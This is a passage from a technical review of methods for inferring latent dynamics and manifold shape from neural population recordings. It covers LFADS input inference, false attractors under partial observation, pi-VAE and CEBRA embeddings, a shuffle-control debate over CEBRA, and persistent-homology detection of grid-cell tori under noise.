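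Unknown inputs caused a more serious failure. Versteeg and colleagues fitted LFADS to the memory task without supplying the pulses and varied the penalty on inferred inputs. Models could recover latent activity almost identical to the truth whether their input estimates were good or bad, but only those with good estimates had the expected fixed points. With a low penalty, the controller supplied a continuous input that resembled the memory itself, so the generator did not need to store the memory. With too high a penalty, the model fit the spikes poorly. The right setting depends on the dataset, and there is no known way to measure the accuracy of inferred inputs in a real recording.

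Even giving a model the true inputs can produce misleading results. When an artificial network controlled a simulated arm, a linear model that had failed on the memory task appeared to capture the latent activity, but much of the structure came directly from the arm's muscle lengths and velocities, which the model had received as inputs. Models can also get time constants wrong. *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* found that models of a decision task could fit the data without preserving the true network's characteristic timescales.

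### When most neurons are missing

The simulated recordings in these tests include a large share of each network's units, whereas a real recording covers a tiny fraction of a circuit. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) studies the consequences with two simulated circuits that add up an input over time. One is a line attractor, in which a pattern of activity excites itself just enough not to decay. The other is a feedforward chain, in which each pattern passes its activity to the next and none sustains itself.

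They recorded 5 percent of the neurons in each circuit and fitted a linear dynamical system with five latent dimensions. Both fits reproduced the activity very well, and both looked like line attractors. An earlier study of aggression in the mouse hypothalamus had scored such models by log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the two longest time constants, and counted scores above 1 as approximate line attractors. Both fits scored above 6, so the longest time constant was more than 64 times the second longest, even though the chain itself had no such slow direction.

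The error arises because a chain's memory lasts roughly the number of stages times the time constant of each stage. With a time constant of 100 milliseconds, 100 stages can hold a memory for about 10 seconds, but five can hold it for only half a second. A small model can therefore produce a long memory only through self-excitation. Qian and colleagues also worked out the limit for a very long chain driven by noise, when only a few consecutive neurons are recorded. In that limit, the first recorded neuron gets its input from an unrecorded one, but in the fitted model it excites itself with a strength of one.

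When the circuit was a line attractor, the fit recovered it even from 5 percent of the neurons. A slow direction in a fitted model is thus weak evidence for a line attractor, and its absence would be stronger evidence against one. In nonlinear circuits with sparse sampling, all four fitting methods that Qian and colleagues compared produced false attractor structure. Many fits contained limit cycles, closed loops that the activity would repeat forever, although the true circuit had none. A ring in a fitted model's dynamics therefore needs as much scrutiny as a ring in the data.

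Recording more neurons would help, because a very sparse sample can give latent dynamics far from the truth even when the analyst knows the equations, according to *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025). Anatomy can also help. In a simulated zebrafish, *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) compared a model with unrestricted connections to one that was given which connections existed between two populations but not their strengths. The unrestricted model replaced the input from one population to the other with false recurrent activity within the second. The restricted model recovered the sign and pattern of the true connections, and after a simulated disturbance it returned to rest much as the true circuit did.

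The most direct test is to disturb the real circuit. Activity in a line attractor should stay at its new position after a push along the line and return to the line after a push away from it, while activity in a chain should pass through the remaining stages and die out. Known disturbances can also make a model identifiable, meaning that the data determine its latent variables up to a known class of transformations. *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) gives conditions under which such disturbances determine the latent dynamics up to an affine map, and applies the approach to electrical stimulation in the human brain. An affine map can stretch, rotate and shift the latent space, but it preserves the number of fixed points and the time constants around them. One condition is that different latent states produce different expected activity in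 the recorded channels, which may fail when the recording leaves out too much of the population.

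## Embedding activity with the help of labels

Known disturbances can make a latent model identifiable, but few recordings include them. Nearly all recordings come with labels, such as the animal's position, the stimulus, or at least the time of each bin. pi-VAE and CEBRA use these labels to narrow down the possible latent variables. This makes the results more reproducible but also harder to interpret, because the labels can shape the embedding. If an analyst supplies headings, for example, a ring may appear partly because headings are circular.

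### The problem with unlabelled models

Without labels, a flexible nonlinear model is not identifiable, because very different latent variables can give the data the same probabilities. For example, suppose a model has two independent latent variables, each with a standard Gaussian distribution. Their joint distribution is the same in every direction, so it doesn't change if each point is rotated around the origin by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. A decoder that reverses this rotation before computing firing rates produces the same population vectors as the original model. The two models fit any recording equally well, so collecting more data cannot show which is right, even though a straight path out from the origin in one is a spiral in the other.

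Labels help because a single decoder has to fit the data for every label value. Suppose the latent points form one Gaussian cluster for each of several reach directions. A swirl around the origin bends the clusters that lie away from the origin into curved shapes, so a model that allows only Gaussian clusters with independent coordinates excludes the swirled version.

### pi-VAE

Zhou and Wei (2020), in *Learning identifiable and interpretable latent models of high-dimensional neural activity using pi-VAE*, turned this idea into the Poisson identifiable variational autoencoder, or pi-VAE. For a label u, latent variables z and population vector y, the model is

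p(y, z | u) = p(z | u) p(y | z).

The first factor, the label prior, gives each latent variable an independent Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance depend on the label. Each value of a discrete label has its own mean and variance, and a neural network computes them for a continuous label. The second factor turns the latent variables into firing rates f(z) and draws Poisson spike counts from those rates. Zhou and Wei build f from blocks that pass part of their input through unchanged, so two different latent points never give the same rates.

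Training maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the spikes given the labels:

E[log p(y | z)] − KL(q(z | y, u) ‖ p(z | u)).

Here q is the estimated distribution of the latent variables, and E is the average over q. This penalty is similar to the one in LFADS, but it pulls the estimates towards the distribution for the current label instead of a fixed distribution.

The estimate q is the product of the label prior and the distribution an encoder infers from the spikes. If the encoder gives a mean of 2 and the label prior a mean of 0, both with a variance of 1, the combined mean is 1. If the spikes are less informative and the encoder's variance rises to 9, the combined mean falls to 0.2. An orderly plot can therefore come largely from the labels. Zhou and Wei checked for this by inferring the trained model's latent variables without the label prior, and found a similar but more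 diffuse structure.

Their identifiability theorem has three conditions. The firing rates must determine the latent point. The statistics that define the latent distribution must have a nonzero derivative almost everywhere. The labels must also change that distribution in enough independent ways, which takes at least mk + 1 label values for m latent variables with k statistics each. If these hold, the data determine the statistics up to an invertible linear map and a shift.

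A Gaussian whose mean and variance both depend on the label has two statistics, z and z², so a model with two latent variables needs five label values. One of Zhou and Wei's simulations has five clusters, which matches this number. In that simulation and in another with a continuous label, pi-VAE recovered latent structure close to the truth from 100 simulated neurons, while an ordinary VAE often distorted it.

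They then fitted four latent variables to 192 neurons in a monkey's premotor cortex, using eight reach directions as labels. By the same count, the theorem requires nine label values for four latent variables, so it does not cover this model. The fit may still be well determined, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. Zhou and Wei acknowledge that the assumptions are hard to verify on real data and treat interpretable latent variables as indirect evidence that the method works.

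In the monkey data, two of the latent variables arranged the eight directions in the same layout as the targets, and the other two followed the time course of the reach. The labels were eight categories that did not indicate which directions were neighbours, so the model must have learned their circular order from the neural activity. Pi-VAE identified the direction correctly from a single 50-millisecond bin 61 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for a decoder based on tuning curves.

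The other recording came from 120 neurons in hippocampal area CA1 of a rat running back and forth on a 1.6-metre track. With position and running direction as labels, two latent variables gave two roughly parallel bands, one for each direction. The median error in decoding position was 12 centimetres, compared with 15 for tuning curves. Zhou and Wei also subtracted the latent position predicted by the label from the inferred one. The difference fluctuated about ten times per second along one latent dimension, close to the frequency of the theta rhythm in the same rat's hippocampus. The labels contained nothing about theta, so this fluctuation is better evidence than the bands are that the model can reveal something new.

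### Pairs instead of a spike model

Schneider, Lee and Mathis (2023) introduced CEBRA in *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*. Like MARBLE, CEBRA uses contrastive learning. It trains a neural network, the encoder, to turn each short stretch of population activity into a point, without modelling how latent variables produce spikes. For the rat data, the encoder reads ten bins, or 250 milliseconds, at a time. CEBRA usually scales each output to length one, so the points lie on a sphere.

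Training compares a reference moment with one positive example, which should land nearby, and many negative examples, which should land farther away and which CEBRA usually draws at random from the whole recording. The analyst's main decision is how to choose the positives:

- In the time mode, the positive is a moment shortly after the reference.
- In the behaviour mode with a continuous label, CEBRA collects the changes in the label over a short interval, picks one at random and adds it to the reference's label. The positive is the moment whose label is closest to the result. If the rat is at 60 centimetres and the change is 4, the positive is a moment when the rat was near 64 centimetres, perhaps on another lap. With a discrete label, the positive is any moment with the same value.
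- The hybrid mode trains some dimensions of the embedding with behaviour and time together and others with time alone, which leaves room for variation that the labels miss.

The loss function, InfoNCE, is

loss = −s₊ + log Σᵢ exp(sᵢ),

where s₊ is the similarity between the reference and the positive, and the sum runs over the n negatives. On the sphere, the similarity is the cosine of the angle between two points, divided by a constant called the temperature.

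Suppose the temperature is 1, the positive has a similarity of 0.9, and three negatives have similarities of 0.5, 0 and −0.8. The exponentials for the negatives are 1.65, 1 and 0.45, which add up to 3.10, so the loss is −0.9 + log 3.10 = 0.23. If training moves the closest negative from 0.5 to −0.5, the loss falls to −0.18. Lowering the temperature makes the loss depend more on close negatives. With the original similarities, the closest negative supplies 99 percent of the sum at a temperature of 0.1, compared with 53 percent at a temperature of 1.

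If the encoder finds no relation between labels and activity and gives every pair the same similarity, the loss is log n. Schneider and colleagues therefore subtract log n from the loss and use the result to compare labels. A lower value means a better fit. For the rat, position and direction together fitted best.

These comparisons need care because the lowest possible loss depends on the label. If the positives come evenly from a tenth of the track, the limit is −log 10, or −2.3. For running direction alone, with half of all moments in each direction, it is −log 2, or −0.69. A fine-grained label that the neurons encode moderately well can therefore give a lower loss than a coarse one that they encode perfectly. Comparing each loss with its own limit would be fairer, and Schneider and colleagues note that this limit can be estimated when the analyst defines the pairs.

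### What the guarantees cover

According to the supplementary notes to *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioural and neural analysis*, the embeddings from two fully trained CEBRA models should be the same up to a linear map if their data have the same latent distribution and the embedded points vary in enough directions. This consistency does not require either model to recover the true latent variables.

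Recovering the true latent variables requires stronger assumptions. In CEBRA's time mode, the recording must cover the latent space evenly, different latent states must produce different activity, and the similarity measure must match how the latent state changes over time. Cosine similarity suits small, symmetrical steps on a sphere, and squared distance suits Gaussian steps in flat space. Under these assumptions, CEBRA recovers the latent variables up to an affine map, so a ring may be stretched but will still be closed.

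In the behaviour mode, the analyst can choose positive samples that satisfy most of these conditions. But the theorem then implies only that the embedding recovers the label, provided that the neural activity encodes it. The embedding omits other latent variables. For an embedding trained on heading, the theory therefore predicts a ring for any population that encodes heading, whatever the shape of the original point cloud.

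### Accuracy and agreement between animals

Schneider and colleagues generated data as in Zhou and Wei's simulation with a continuous label, then measured how well a linear map from each embedding predicted the true latent variables. Over 100 runs, CEBRA's behaviour mode scored significantly higher than pi-VAE, t-SNE and UMAP.

They then compared embeddings from four rats on the same kind of track, with 48 to 120 neurons each. They averaged the embedded points within 100 position bins for each running direction, and used linear regression to predict one rat's averages from another's. CEBRA's behaviour mode gave significantly more consistent results than LFADS or an improved version of pi-VAE. Some of this consistency is expected, because all the rats' encoders were trained on the same kind of labels and the comparison matched the bins by position. The time mode used no position labels, so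 the similar-looking embedding it produced is more informative.

CEBRA decoded the rat's position in Zhou and Wei's data with a median error of about 5 centimetres, compared with 12 for their pi-VAE. CEBRA's longer input window explains little of this difference. It used ten bins at a time and the original pi-VAE used one, but when Schneider and colleagues gave pi-VAE ten bins as well, its error fell only to 11 centimetres.

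CEBRA also worked on other kinds of data. Using recordings from a monkey's somatosensory cortex, it explained 88 percent of the variance in hand position on held-out trials, compared with 82 percent for the improved pi-VAE and 74 percent for a linear regression on all the neurons. For mice watching a film, the labels were visual features that an image-recognition network had extracted from each frame. After training on earlier showings, CEBRA identified which part of the film a mouse was watching in the last showing to within a second more than 95 percent of the time.

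### A ring or a covered sphere

Scaling all points to lie on a sphere can create a cavity in the embedding that comes from the scaling rather than the neurons. If the encoder learns nothing and scatters its points evenly over an ordinary sphere, the embedding has a sphere's Betti numbers (1, 0, 1) instead of a ring's (1, 1, 0).

Schneider and colleagues computed persistent cohomology on 1,000 random points from the rat embedding. They counted a bar only if it outlasted every bar of the same dimension in 500 embeddings trained on shuffled labels. Both the behaviour mode and the time mode gave a ring whose circular coordinate matched the rat's position. A round trip on the linear track traces a loop in neural activity because many place cells fire differently in the two running directions. The ring also appeared with 8, 16, 32 and 64 embedding dimensions. In those higher-dimensional spaces,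 an evenly covered sphere would have no ordinary cavity, since its only hole is one dimension lower than the space that contains it.

The result rules out an evenly covered sphere. It is weaker evidence that the population vectors themselves form a ring, because the position and direction labels already describe a round trip. The time mode gives stronger evidence of a ring, and finding one in the original population vectors would be stronger still.

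### Shuffled labels and shuffled activity

In the CEBRA GitHub issue *How to test for: overfitting in CEBRA Supervised Embeddings*, Jake Graving described a test that seemed to undermine the method. Graving shuffled the neural data from the example rat and monkey recordings and left the labels intact. The resulting embeddings closely resembled the originals, decoding accuracy stayed high and the loss stayed low. Graving concluded that any sufficiently flexible encoder would give such results whether or not the neurons encoded the labels, and called for a correction or, failing that, a retraction. The code, *cebra_shuffle_overfit*, dates from February and March 2025.

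Schneider and colleagues had already run a control, but with shuffled labels. Decoding the rat's position from the resulting embedding gave a median error of 44.7 centimetres, compared with 5.8 with the correct labels. Guessing positions at random on a 1.6-metre track would give an error of about 47 centimetres.

Shuffling either the neural activity or the behavioural labels breaks the link between them, but only shuffling the activity leaves an orderly target for the encoder to memorise. When only the activity is shuffled, the positive sample for a rat at 60 centimetres still comes from nearby on the track. A large enough network can memorise where each shuffled population vector belongs and arrange the points in a loop. When the labels are shuffled, successive labels can differ by almost any distance, so the positive sample can come from almost anywhere on the track and the encoder has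 little structure to memorise. A control with shuffled labels can therefore produce a disordered embedding, which seems reassuring, even if the same network would memorise shuffled activity.

Held-out data provide a check that neither shuffle provides alone. An encoder that has memorised its training data cannot place new moments correctly, so its decoding error on them should be near chance. Graving later edited the report to say that the problem arises only with small datasets, large models and long training, and that checking a separate validation set and the loss curves reveals it. Graving also acknowledged that the published results came from held-out test sets and that the original statements had overestimated the problem. CEBRA's developers added guidance on validation and made it more prominent in their demonstrations.

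This resolves the objection to the decoding results. The objection applies more strongly to the homology check, because Schneider and colleagues trained the behaviour model for it on the full dataset and set the threshold with shuffled labels. Memorisation could in principle produce a ring that passes that test. The time-mode ring makes memorisation unlikely to be the whole explanation for the rat's ring, but anyone repeating the check should compute the barcode on held-out moments. The documentation that Graving quoted also advised users to enlarge the model if embeddings were inconsistent between runs. Memorising the same labels would also raise consistency, so consistency alone is a poor basis for choosing model size.

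### Comparisons with later decoders

CEBRA's loss uses one positive at a time and doesn't reward placing the other points in the right order. Rare labels, such as very fast movements, also seldom appear as positives. *Neural Embeddings Rank* (Chen, Yang and Wang, 2024) replaces this loss with one that ranks the points. For each reference, every other point in the batch serves once as the positive, and the negatives are the points whose labels are at least as far from the reference's label as the positive's label is. Training therefore pushes distances in the embedding into the same order as differences between labels.

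With three dimensions and a linear decoder, the ranking method explained 71 percent of the variance in hand velocity on held-out trials from a monkey's motor cortex, and 64 percent when the decoder was trained on a different session. CEBRA and pi-VAE did worse than always predicting the average velocity. Much of this difference came from the decoder. With a nearest-neighbour decoder and 16 dimensions, CEBRA explained 75 percent within a session, about the same as the ranking method's 76, and pi-VAE explained 87. But between sessions, both still failed, while the ranking method explained 70 percent.

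The sessions had different numbers of neurons, so each needed its own encoder, trained on that session's movements. The successful transfer shows that the embeddings shared a layout, as expected from training them to match the order of the labels. The ranking method, like CEBRA, failed when Chen and colleagues trained it on all 108 conditions of a task with straight and curved reaches.

*BrainWideBench* tests decoding more broadly, using recordings from mice that turned a wheel to report what they saw. The table shows average scores over 29 sessions from 13 mice for three methods trained separately on each session. The convolutional network (CNN) learned to predict the labels directly.

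| Quantity decoded | Linear | CEBRA | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licking | 0.151 | 0.327 | 0.549 |
| Whisker movement | 0.175 | 0.280 | 0.389 |
| Wheel speed | 0.219 | 0.200 | 0.330 |
| Right paw speed | 0.091 | 0.164 | 0.225 |
| Left paw speed | 0.084 | 0.121 | 0.194 |
| Reward | 0.813 | 0.780 | 0.887 |
| Choice | 0.614 | 0.521 | 0.621 |
| Stimulus contrast | 0.219 | 0.198 | 0.205 |

The last three rows give balanced accuracy, and the others show how much of the variation the method explained. CEBRA's average rank was 7.44, tenth of the 11 methods and just ahead of the linear decoder at 7.73. It did worse than the linear decoder on four of the eight quantities and worse than the CNN on all eight. It predicted choice barely better than chance.

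All the methods were trained on the first 40 percent of each session's trials and tested on the last 40 percent. This made the test demanding, because the recording might have drifted in between, but the split was the same for every method. The results suggest that an analyst who only wants to decode behaviour should use a method trained directly for that purpose. They do not show how consistent or faithful CEBRA's embeddings are.

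### From latent variables back to neurons

An embedding does not show which neurons encode which latent variable. Measuring how much each embedding coordinate changes when one neuron's activity changes can give the wrong answer. Suppose neuron 1 fires at a rate of z₁ + z₂ and neuron 2 at a rate of z₂. To recover z₁, the encoder must subtract neuron 2's rate from neuron 1's, so the coordinate for z₁ depends on neuron 2, although neuron 2 does not encode z₁.

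*Time-series attribution maps with regularized contrastive learning* (Schneider, González Laiz and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with an extension called xCEBRA. It inverts the encoder's Jacobian, the matrix of these sensitivities, to estimate how each neuron responds to each latent variable. In the example, the encoder's matrix has rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and its inverse has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). The zero in the inverse correctly shows that neuron 2 does not respond to z₁.

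If the method's assumptions hold, the guarantee covers which entries are zero, but not the size of the others. On simulated data, xCEBRA identified these connections better than earlier attribution methods, including ones trained with supervision. One assumption is that each latent variable's next value depends only on its own current value. Real behaviour can violate this, since an animal's next position also depends on its heading.

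TRACE (Schmors, Gonschorek et al., 2025) also uses contrastive learning, but each point in its embedding is a neuron instead of a moment. It needs repeated trials with the same stimulus instead of behavioural labels. For each neuron, TRACE randomly splits the trials into two halves, averages the responses in each half, and uses the two averages as a positive pair. This trains the encoder to ignore variation between trials. The output is a two-dimensional map with the same distance-based similarity as t-SNE.

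In a simulation, two types of neuron had 30-second responses that differed only in the last 5 seconds, after a noisy baseline. TRACE separated the types at noise levels where t-SNE and UMAP failed, because distances between whole responses mostly reflected the baseline. On recordings of 71,021 nerve endings in the mouse superior colliculus, a visual area of the midbrain, the advantage was smaller. TRACE had the best average rank over six measures, but t-SNE was slightly better at placing endings of the same response type next to each other (70.7 percent against 69.7). TRACE's map correlated more strongly with recording depth (0.54 against 0.42 for t-SNE), although depth was not used in training. It also separated out a group of signals that turned out to be stimulus light leaking into the recording.

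## How much noise and how little data the methods tolerate

A search for a ring or torus can fail because the recording has too few neurons or time points, because the activity never reached part of the manifold, or because noise affects every neuron. A longer recording fixes only some of these problems. Simulations can separate their effects, because the researcher knows the true shape and can change one factor at a time.

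### Neurons and recording time

Kang and colleagues simulated grid cells for a rat following a real path through a circular enclosure 1.8 metres wide. The path lasted 1,000 seconds, which gave 5,000 population vectors in 0.2-second bins, and farthest-point sampling reduced these to 1,000. They ranked the loop bars by length and found the largest gap between consecutive lengths. A run succeeded if exactly two bars lay above that gap, whether or not the analysis also found a cavity. They repeated each condition on 100 simulated datasets.

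About 20 noise-free cells were enough to find the two loops reliably. The recording had to last at least 100 seconds, or 500 population vectors. Higher-dimensional shapes need far more data. Five hundred points on a torus amount to about 22 in each direction, and the same spacing on a 3-torus would require about 11,000 points, or 37 minutes of recording.

Spiking noise raises the number of cells needed. Kang and colleagues drew random spike counts with different Fano factors (the variance of the count divided by its mean). In the range found in mammalian cortex, about 0.5 to 1.5, the analysis needed about 80 cells. The simulated cells fired at up to 40 spikes per second. With Poisson noise, a cell firing at a quarter of that rate would be twice as noisy relative to its mean, and Kang and colleagues accept that real recordings may need many more cells. However, Hermansen and colleagues found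 tori in groups of as few as 25 real neurons, using smoothing and PCA that these simulations lacked, so 80 is a guide for one way of processing the data rather than a minimum.

The analysis worked without cleanly separated neurons. When Kang and colleagues replaced single cells with random weighted sums of many grid cells, the summed signals had no recognisable grid pattern, but the success rate hardly changed. Random mixing roughly preserves the distances between population vectors, which are the only information persistent homology uses.

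### Incomplete coverage

Two grid modules recorded together should trace a 4-torus, but Kang and colleagues could not find it reliably with their original modules. The first module had a grid spacing of 40 centimetres, so only about 18 of its repeating tiles fit in the enclosure, and the two patterns overlapped in too few ways. When the team shrank the spacing of both patterns to a quarter, about 290 of the first module's tiles fit, and they could detect all of the torus's four loops with enough cells.

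A longer recording in the same enclosure would not have solved this problem. The activity of both modules depends on the rat's position, so a second visit to a place adds no new combination of angles. New combinations require a larger enclosure, or activity that changes independently in the two modules, as it might in sleep.

### Variability that more cells cannot overcome

Some departures from the ideal grid pattern made little difference, including stretching the pattern or rotating it relative to the walls. Smaller firing fields required more cells, since each cell then covered less of the tile. But three kinds of variability caused failures that more cells could not repair once they passed a critical level:

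- random shifts in the position of each firing field;
- differences in shape and firing rate between one cell's fields;
- differences in spacing and orientation between cells.

Kang and colleagues explain that beyond this level each new neuron adds more irregularity than information about the torus. Unlike spiking noise, the irregularity is the same on every visit, so it does not average out. If the fields vary enough, places one grid spacing apart no longer give the same population vector, and the activity becomes a distorted copy of the floor, which has no holes. Failing to find a torus is then arguably the correct result. Before computing a barcode, an analyst can check for this by measuring how much the firing maps vary.

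### Mixed populations

Electrodes often pick up several kinds of neuron. In the simulations, the grid-cell torus remained detectable as long as cells with irregular or no spatial tuning were less than twice as numerous as the grid cells.

When a recording mixes two populations that each have loops, the number of loops in the barcode can depend on the populations' relative sizes. Grid cells and head-direction cells together should trace a 3-torus, and the analysis found three loops when neither group was much larger than the other. It found only two with mostly grid cells and one with mostly head-direction cells. Squared distances add up over neurons, so the size of a loop in the state space grows roughly as the square root of the number of cells that encode it. With nine times as many grid cells as head-direction cells of similar strength, the heading loop would be about a third the size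 of the others, and a rule based on the largest gap could easily discard it.

Adding grid cells to conjunctive cells (those tuned to both grid position and heading) from the same module should not change the shape, because the conjunctive cells already encode all three angles. But detecting the shape reliably took at least 120 conjunctive cells and 240 cells in total. Detection failed when grid cells outnumbered conjunctive cells by more than about 1.5 to one, so the number of long bars can depend on where the electrodes were.

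### How noise hides a loop

Noise in every dimension makes all distances more alike. Suppose the points lie on a circle of radius 1 in d dimensions, and each coordinate of each point has Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If two points were originally δ apart, their squared distance now averages δ² + 2σ²d, as Damrich and colleagues show. With σ = 0.25, the square roots of these averages are:

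| Original positions | 2 dimensions | 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Same point on the circle | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Opposite points | 2.1 | 3.2 |

In two dimensions, opposite points are four times as far apart as points that started in the same place, but in 50 dimensions they are only 1.3 times as far apart. Statisticians call this shrinking of the ratio distance concentration.

The increase in the average distance alone would not hide the loop. If every squared distance rose by exactly 6.25, the links would enter in the same order and the barcode would still have one loop, with a bar running from 2.5 to about 3.0 instead of from near zero to 1.73. But individual distances also vary. For two points that started in the same place, the standard deviation of the distance is about 0.25, nearly half the length of the shortened bar. Some links across the ring therefore enter before links between true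 neighbours. The variation also creates false loops, whose bars cannot be distinguished from the true one.

In two dimensions, noise pushes some points into the middle of the ring and fills the loop early, but in 50 dimensions almost no points land there. Methods that protect against stray points inside a ring therefore do little against high-dimensional noise.

Recording more neurons makes the shape easier to find if those neurons are tuned to the latent variable. Each neuron adds a dimension and some noise, but a tuned neuron also moves different states further apart. Neurons unrelated to the latent variable add only noise, so recording more of them makes the shape harder to find. If N neurons are equally well tuned and equally noisy, the squared distance due to tuning grows in proportion to N, while the random variation in squared distance grows only as √N. Quadrupling the number of tuned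 neurons therefore makes the shape stand out twice as clearly, which fits Kang and colleagues' finding that extra cells compensate for spiking noise.

### The limit of many dimensions

*Curse of Dimensionality on Persistence Diagrams* (Hiraoka, Imoto and colleagues, 2024) proves that if the number of dimensions d grows while the number of points and the size of the original shape stay fixed, noise of variance ν on each axis brings every pairwise distance to within a bounded amount of √(2νd). The points come to resemble the corners of a regular simplex, which are all equally far apart and form no loops or cavities. In the Vietoris–Rips barcode, any loop bars stay bounded in length but start at ever larger scales, so their position eventually bears no relation to the original shape.

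Even very little noise on each axis adds up to a large distance when there are many dimensions. In one example, 500 points filled a square of side 2, with noise of standard deviation 0.003 on each axis. In 10,000 dimensions, two noisy samples of the same point in the square would typically be 0.45 apart. The theorem is most relevant when a recording has more neurons than points and few of the neurons carry signal. Most grid-cell recordings are far from this limit because they have about a hundred neurons and thousands of time bins, but noise can still hide a loop in 50 dimensions.

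The proposed remedy is normalised PCA, which keeps the first s principal axes, where s is the dimension of the space the original shape occupies, and rescales them to equal variance. Hiraoka and colleagues prove that the error in the barcode then stays bounded however many noisy dimensions there are. This is a weak guarantee, because a method that returned the same barcode for any data would also satisfy it. They also show that in the limit the leading axes are those of the noise, and that the average squared distance between projected points is 2s whatever the original distances were, so the projection loses the original geometry.

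PCA can still work well at moderate dimensions. When Damrich and colleagues tested it on noisy curves, it did about as well as their best methods on a circle but worse on two more complicated shapes. Rescaling the axes gave no consistent benefit. Keeping too many axes left noise in the data, and keeping too few lost the shape, so the analyst needs to know the right number in advance. Theory predicts that number for grid cells (six), but this is unusual.

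### Effective resistance

Damrich and colleagues replace Euclidean distance with distances based on random walks through a neighbour graph. One is diffusion distance, which compares where walkers from two points end up. The other is effective resistance, the electrical resistance between two points if every link is a one-ohm resistor, which is low when many short routes connect them. It also equals the average number of steps a random walker takes to go from one point to the other and back, divided by twice the number of links in the graph.

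In a large graph, this resistance R approaches 1/dᵢ + 1/dⱼ, which depends only on how many links each point has and not on where the points are. Damrich and colleagues therefore use a corrected version,

R − 1/dᵢ − 1/dⱼ + 2Aᵢⱼ/(dᵢdⱼ),

where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if the points are linked and 0 otherwise. On the earlier example of 100 points around a circle, each with 20 links, R between opposite points is 0.148. The degrees alone account for 0.1, which leaves a corrected value of 0.048. One false link between the two points reduces this to 0.038, a drop of about a fifth, whereas it cuts the shortest path from five links to one.

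Damrich and colleagues prove that the corrected resistance is proportional to the sum of the squared diffusion distances at t = 1, 1.5, 2 and so on. So it combines many scales, and the analyst only has to choose the number of neighbours.

### A comparison of distances

Damrich and colleagues' benchmark used 1,000 points from each of five shapes: a circle, two linked circles, a circle squeezed almost into a figure of eight, a sphere and a torus. They placed the points in 2 to 50 dimensions and added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.35 per axis. For a shape with m true holes, the score was (pₘ − pₘ₊₁)/pₘ, where pₘ is the length of the m-th longest bar. A score near one means that the m longest bars are all much longer than the rest. They set the score to zero if every bar ended at less than 1.25 times the scale at which it began.

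| Distance | Result for the circle in 50 dimensions |
|---|---|
| Euclidean | Score reached zero at noise of about 0.2 |
| Fermat | No improvement |
| Distance-to-measure, which allows for points with distant neighbours | Score reached zero at about 0.15 |
| Shortest paths through the graph; t-SNE or UMAP weights | Modest improvement |
| Distances on a flat t-SNE or UMAP map | Very good |
| Effective resistance, diffusion distance, Laplacian eigenmaps | Nearly perfect up to about 0.3 |

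The 1.25 rule affects this comparison because noise raises the start and end of a bar together, so a bar can fail the rule even if it is the longest by far. Without the rule, distance-to-measure did about as well as Euclidean distance. But the rule does not explain why Euclidean distance failed, because at a noise level of 0.25 the true loop did not stand out even without the rule. Flat maps are also limited because they cannot contain a cavity.

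The team then tested the distances on six single-cell RNA-sequencing datasets, which record the activity of many genes in individual cells. Cells at different stages of division should form a loop. The malaria dataset, with 1,787 cells and 5,156 genes, should have two loops, one for the parasite's replication in blood and one for its passage between mosquito and host. Correlation distance missed the two loops, while effective resistance and diffusion distance found both with scores above 0.9. The random-walk methods also scored best across the six datasets.

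These results on real data are encouraging, but they come from cases where biologists already knew the shape. Damrich and colleagues reported each method's results at its best setting for each dataset, which an analyst cannot identify when the shape is unknown. Effective resistance had only two settings to choose from, though, and its performance changed little over a wide range of neighbour counts in further tests on the synthetic curves. Some of the longest loops in the single-cell data were implausible when the team traced them through the cells, so a high score alone does not establish that a loop is real.

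### Where random-walk distances fail

On the torus, the shape most relevant to grid cells, effective resistance was no better than Euclidean distance with 1,000 points, and diffusion distance was worse. With 5,000 points, effective resistance and diffusion distance were better than the other methods at finding the two loops. Only distances from t-SNE or UMAP weights reliably improved on Euclidean distance at finding the torus's cavity, and only at low noise. This gives some support to the UMAP-based distances that Gardner and colleagues used.

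Diffusion distance failed on the torus for the same reason it succeeded on the circle. After many steps, it keeps only the patterns that vary most slowly across the graph. The first two are enough to describe a circle. The simulated torus was longer in one direction than the other, so its first four patterns all described the long loop, and only the fifth and sixth described the short one. Eight steps nearly erased those two patterns. With two steps, diffusion distance performed as well as Euclidean distance. This failure is less likely for a grid module, whose two loops are equally long, but it could affect a 3-torus whose heading loop is smaller than its position loops.

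Diffusion distance also got steadily worse as Damrich and colleagues added outliers in 50 dimensions, while effective resistance was less sensitive. Both eventually failed in thousands of dimensions, although they tolerated more than ten times as many dimensions as Euclidean distance. When the team published the comparison, no one had proved how much noise either distance could withstand.

### Simulating one's own recording

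General figures such as 80 cells or 100 seconds are a poor guide to a particular experiment. An analyst can instead estimate how often the method would succeed if the proposed manifold were real:

1. Give the simulated cells tuning curves on the proposed manifold, with the widths, firing rates and irregularities of the recorded cells, and use the same number of cells.
2. Drive them with the animal's recorded path, so that the simulation has the same gaps in coverage.
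3. Draw spike counts with the measured variability. For a mean λ and Fano factor F, Kang and colleagues multiply F by a Poisson count with mean λ/F.
4. Apply exactly the same smoothing, sampling, distance and decision rule as for the real data.
5. Repeat about 100 times and record the share of successes. Sampling error in this share is then at most five percentage points.

The decision rule should also check that the loops are the right ones, for example by comparing their circular coordinates with the simulated angles. In one test by Damrich and colleagues, which used Fermat distance on a very noisy circle, the largest-gap rule gave the correct number of loops, one, in nine of ten runs, but in eight of those nine the loop was clearly noise.

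Repeating the simulation with twice the cells, half the noise or a longer path indicates which change would help most. Computing time may limit the number of runs. On Damrich and colleagues' machine, finding loops among 1,000 points took about 12 seconds, but finding cavities on a noise-free sphere took 78 minutes on average. A hundred of the cavity searches would take more than five days on one processor.

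The success rate applies to real recordings only to the extent that the simulation resembles them. Real neurons share rhythms and fluctuations that a simple model leaves out, and these can make the shape harder or easier to find. In di Sarra and colleagues' simulations, for example, a shared oscillation made the torus clearer.

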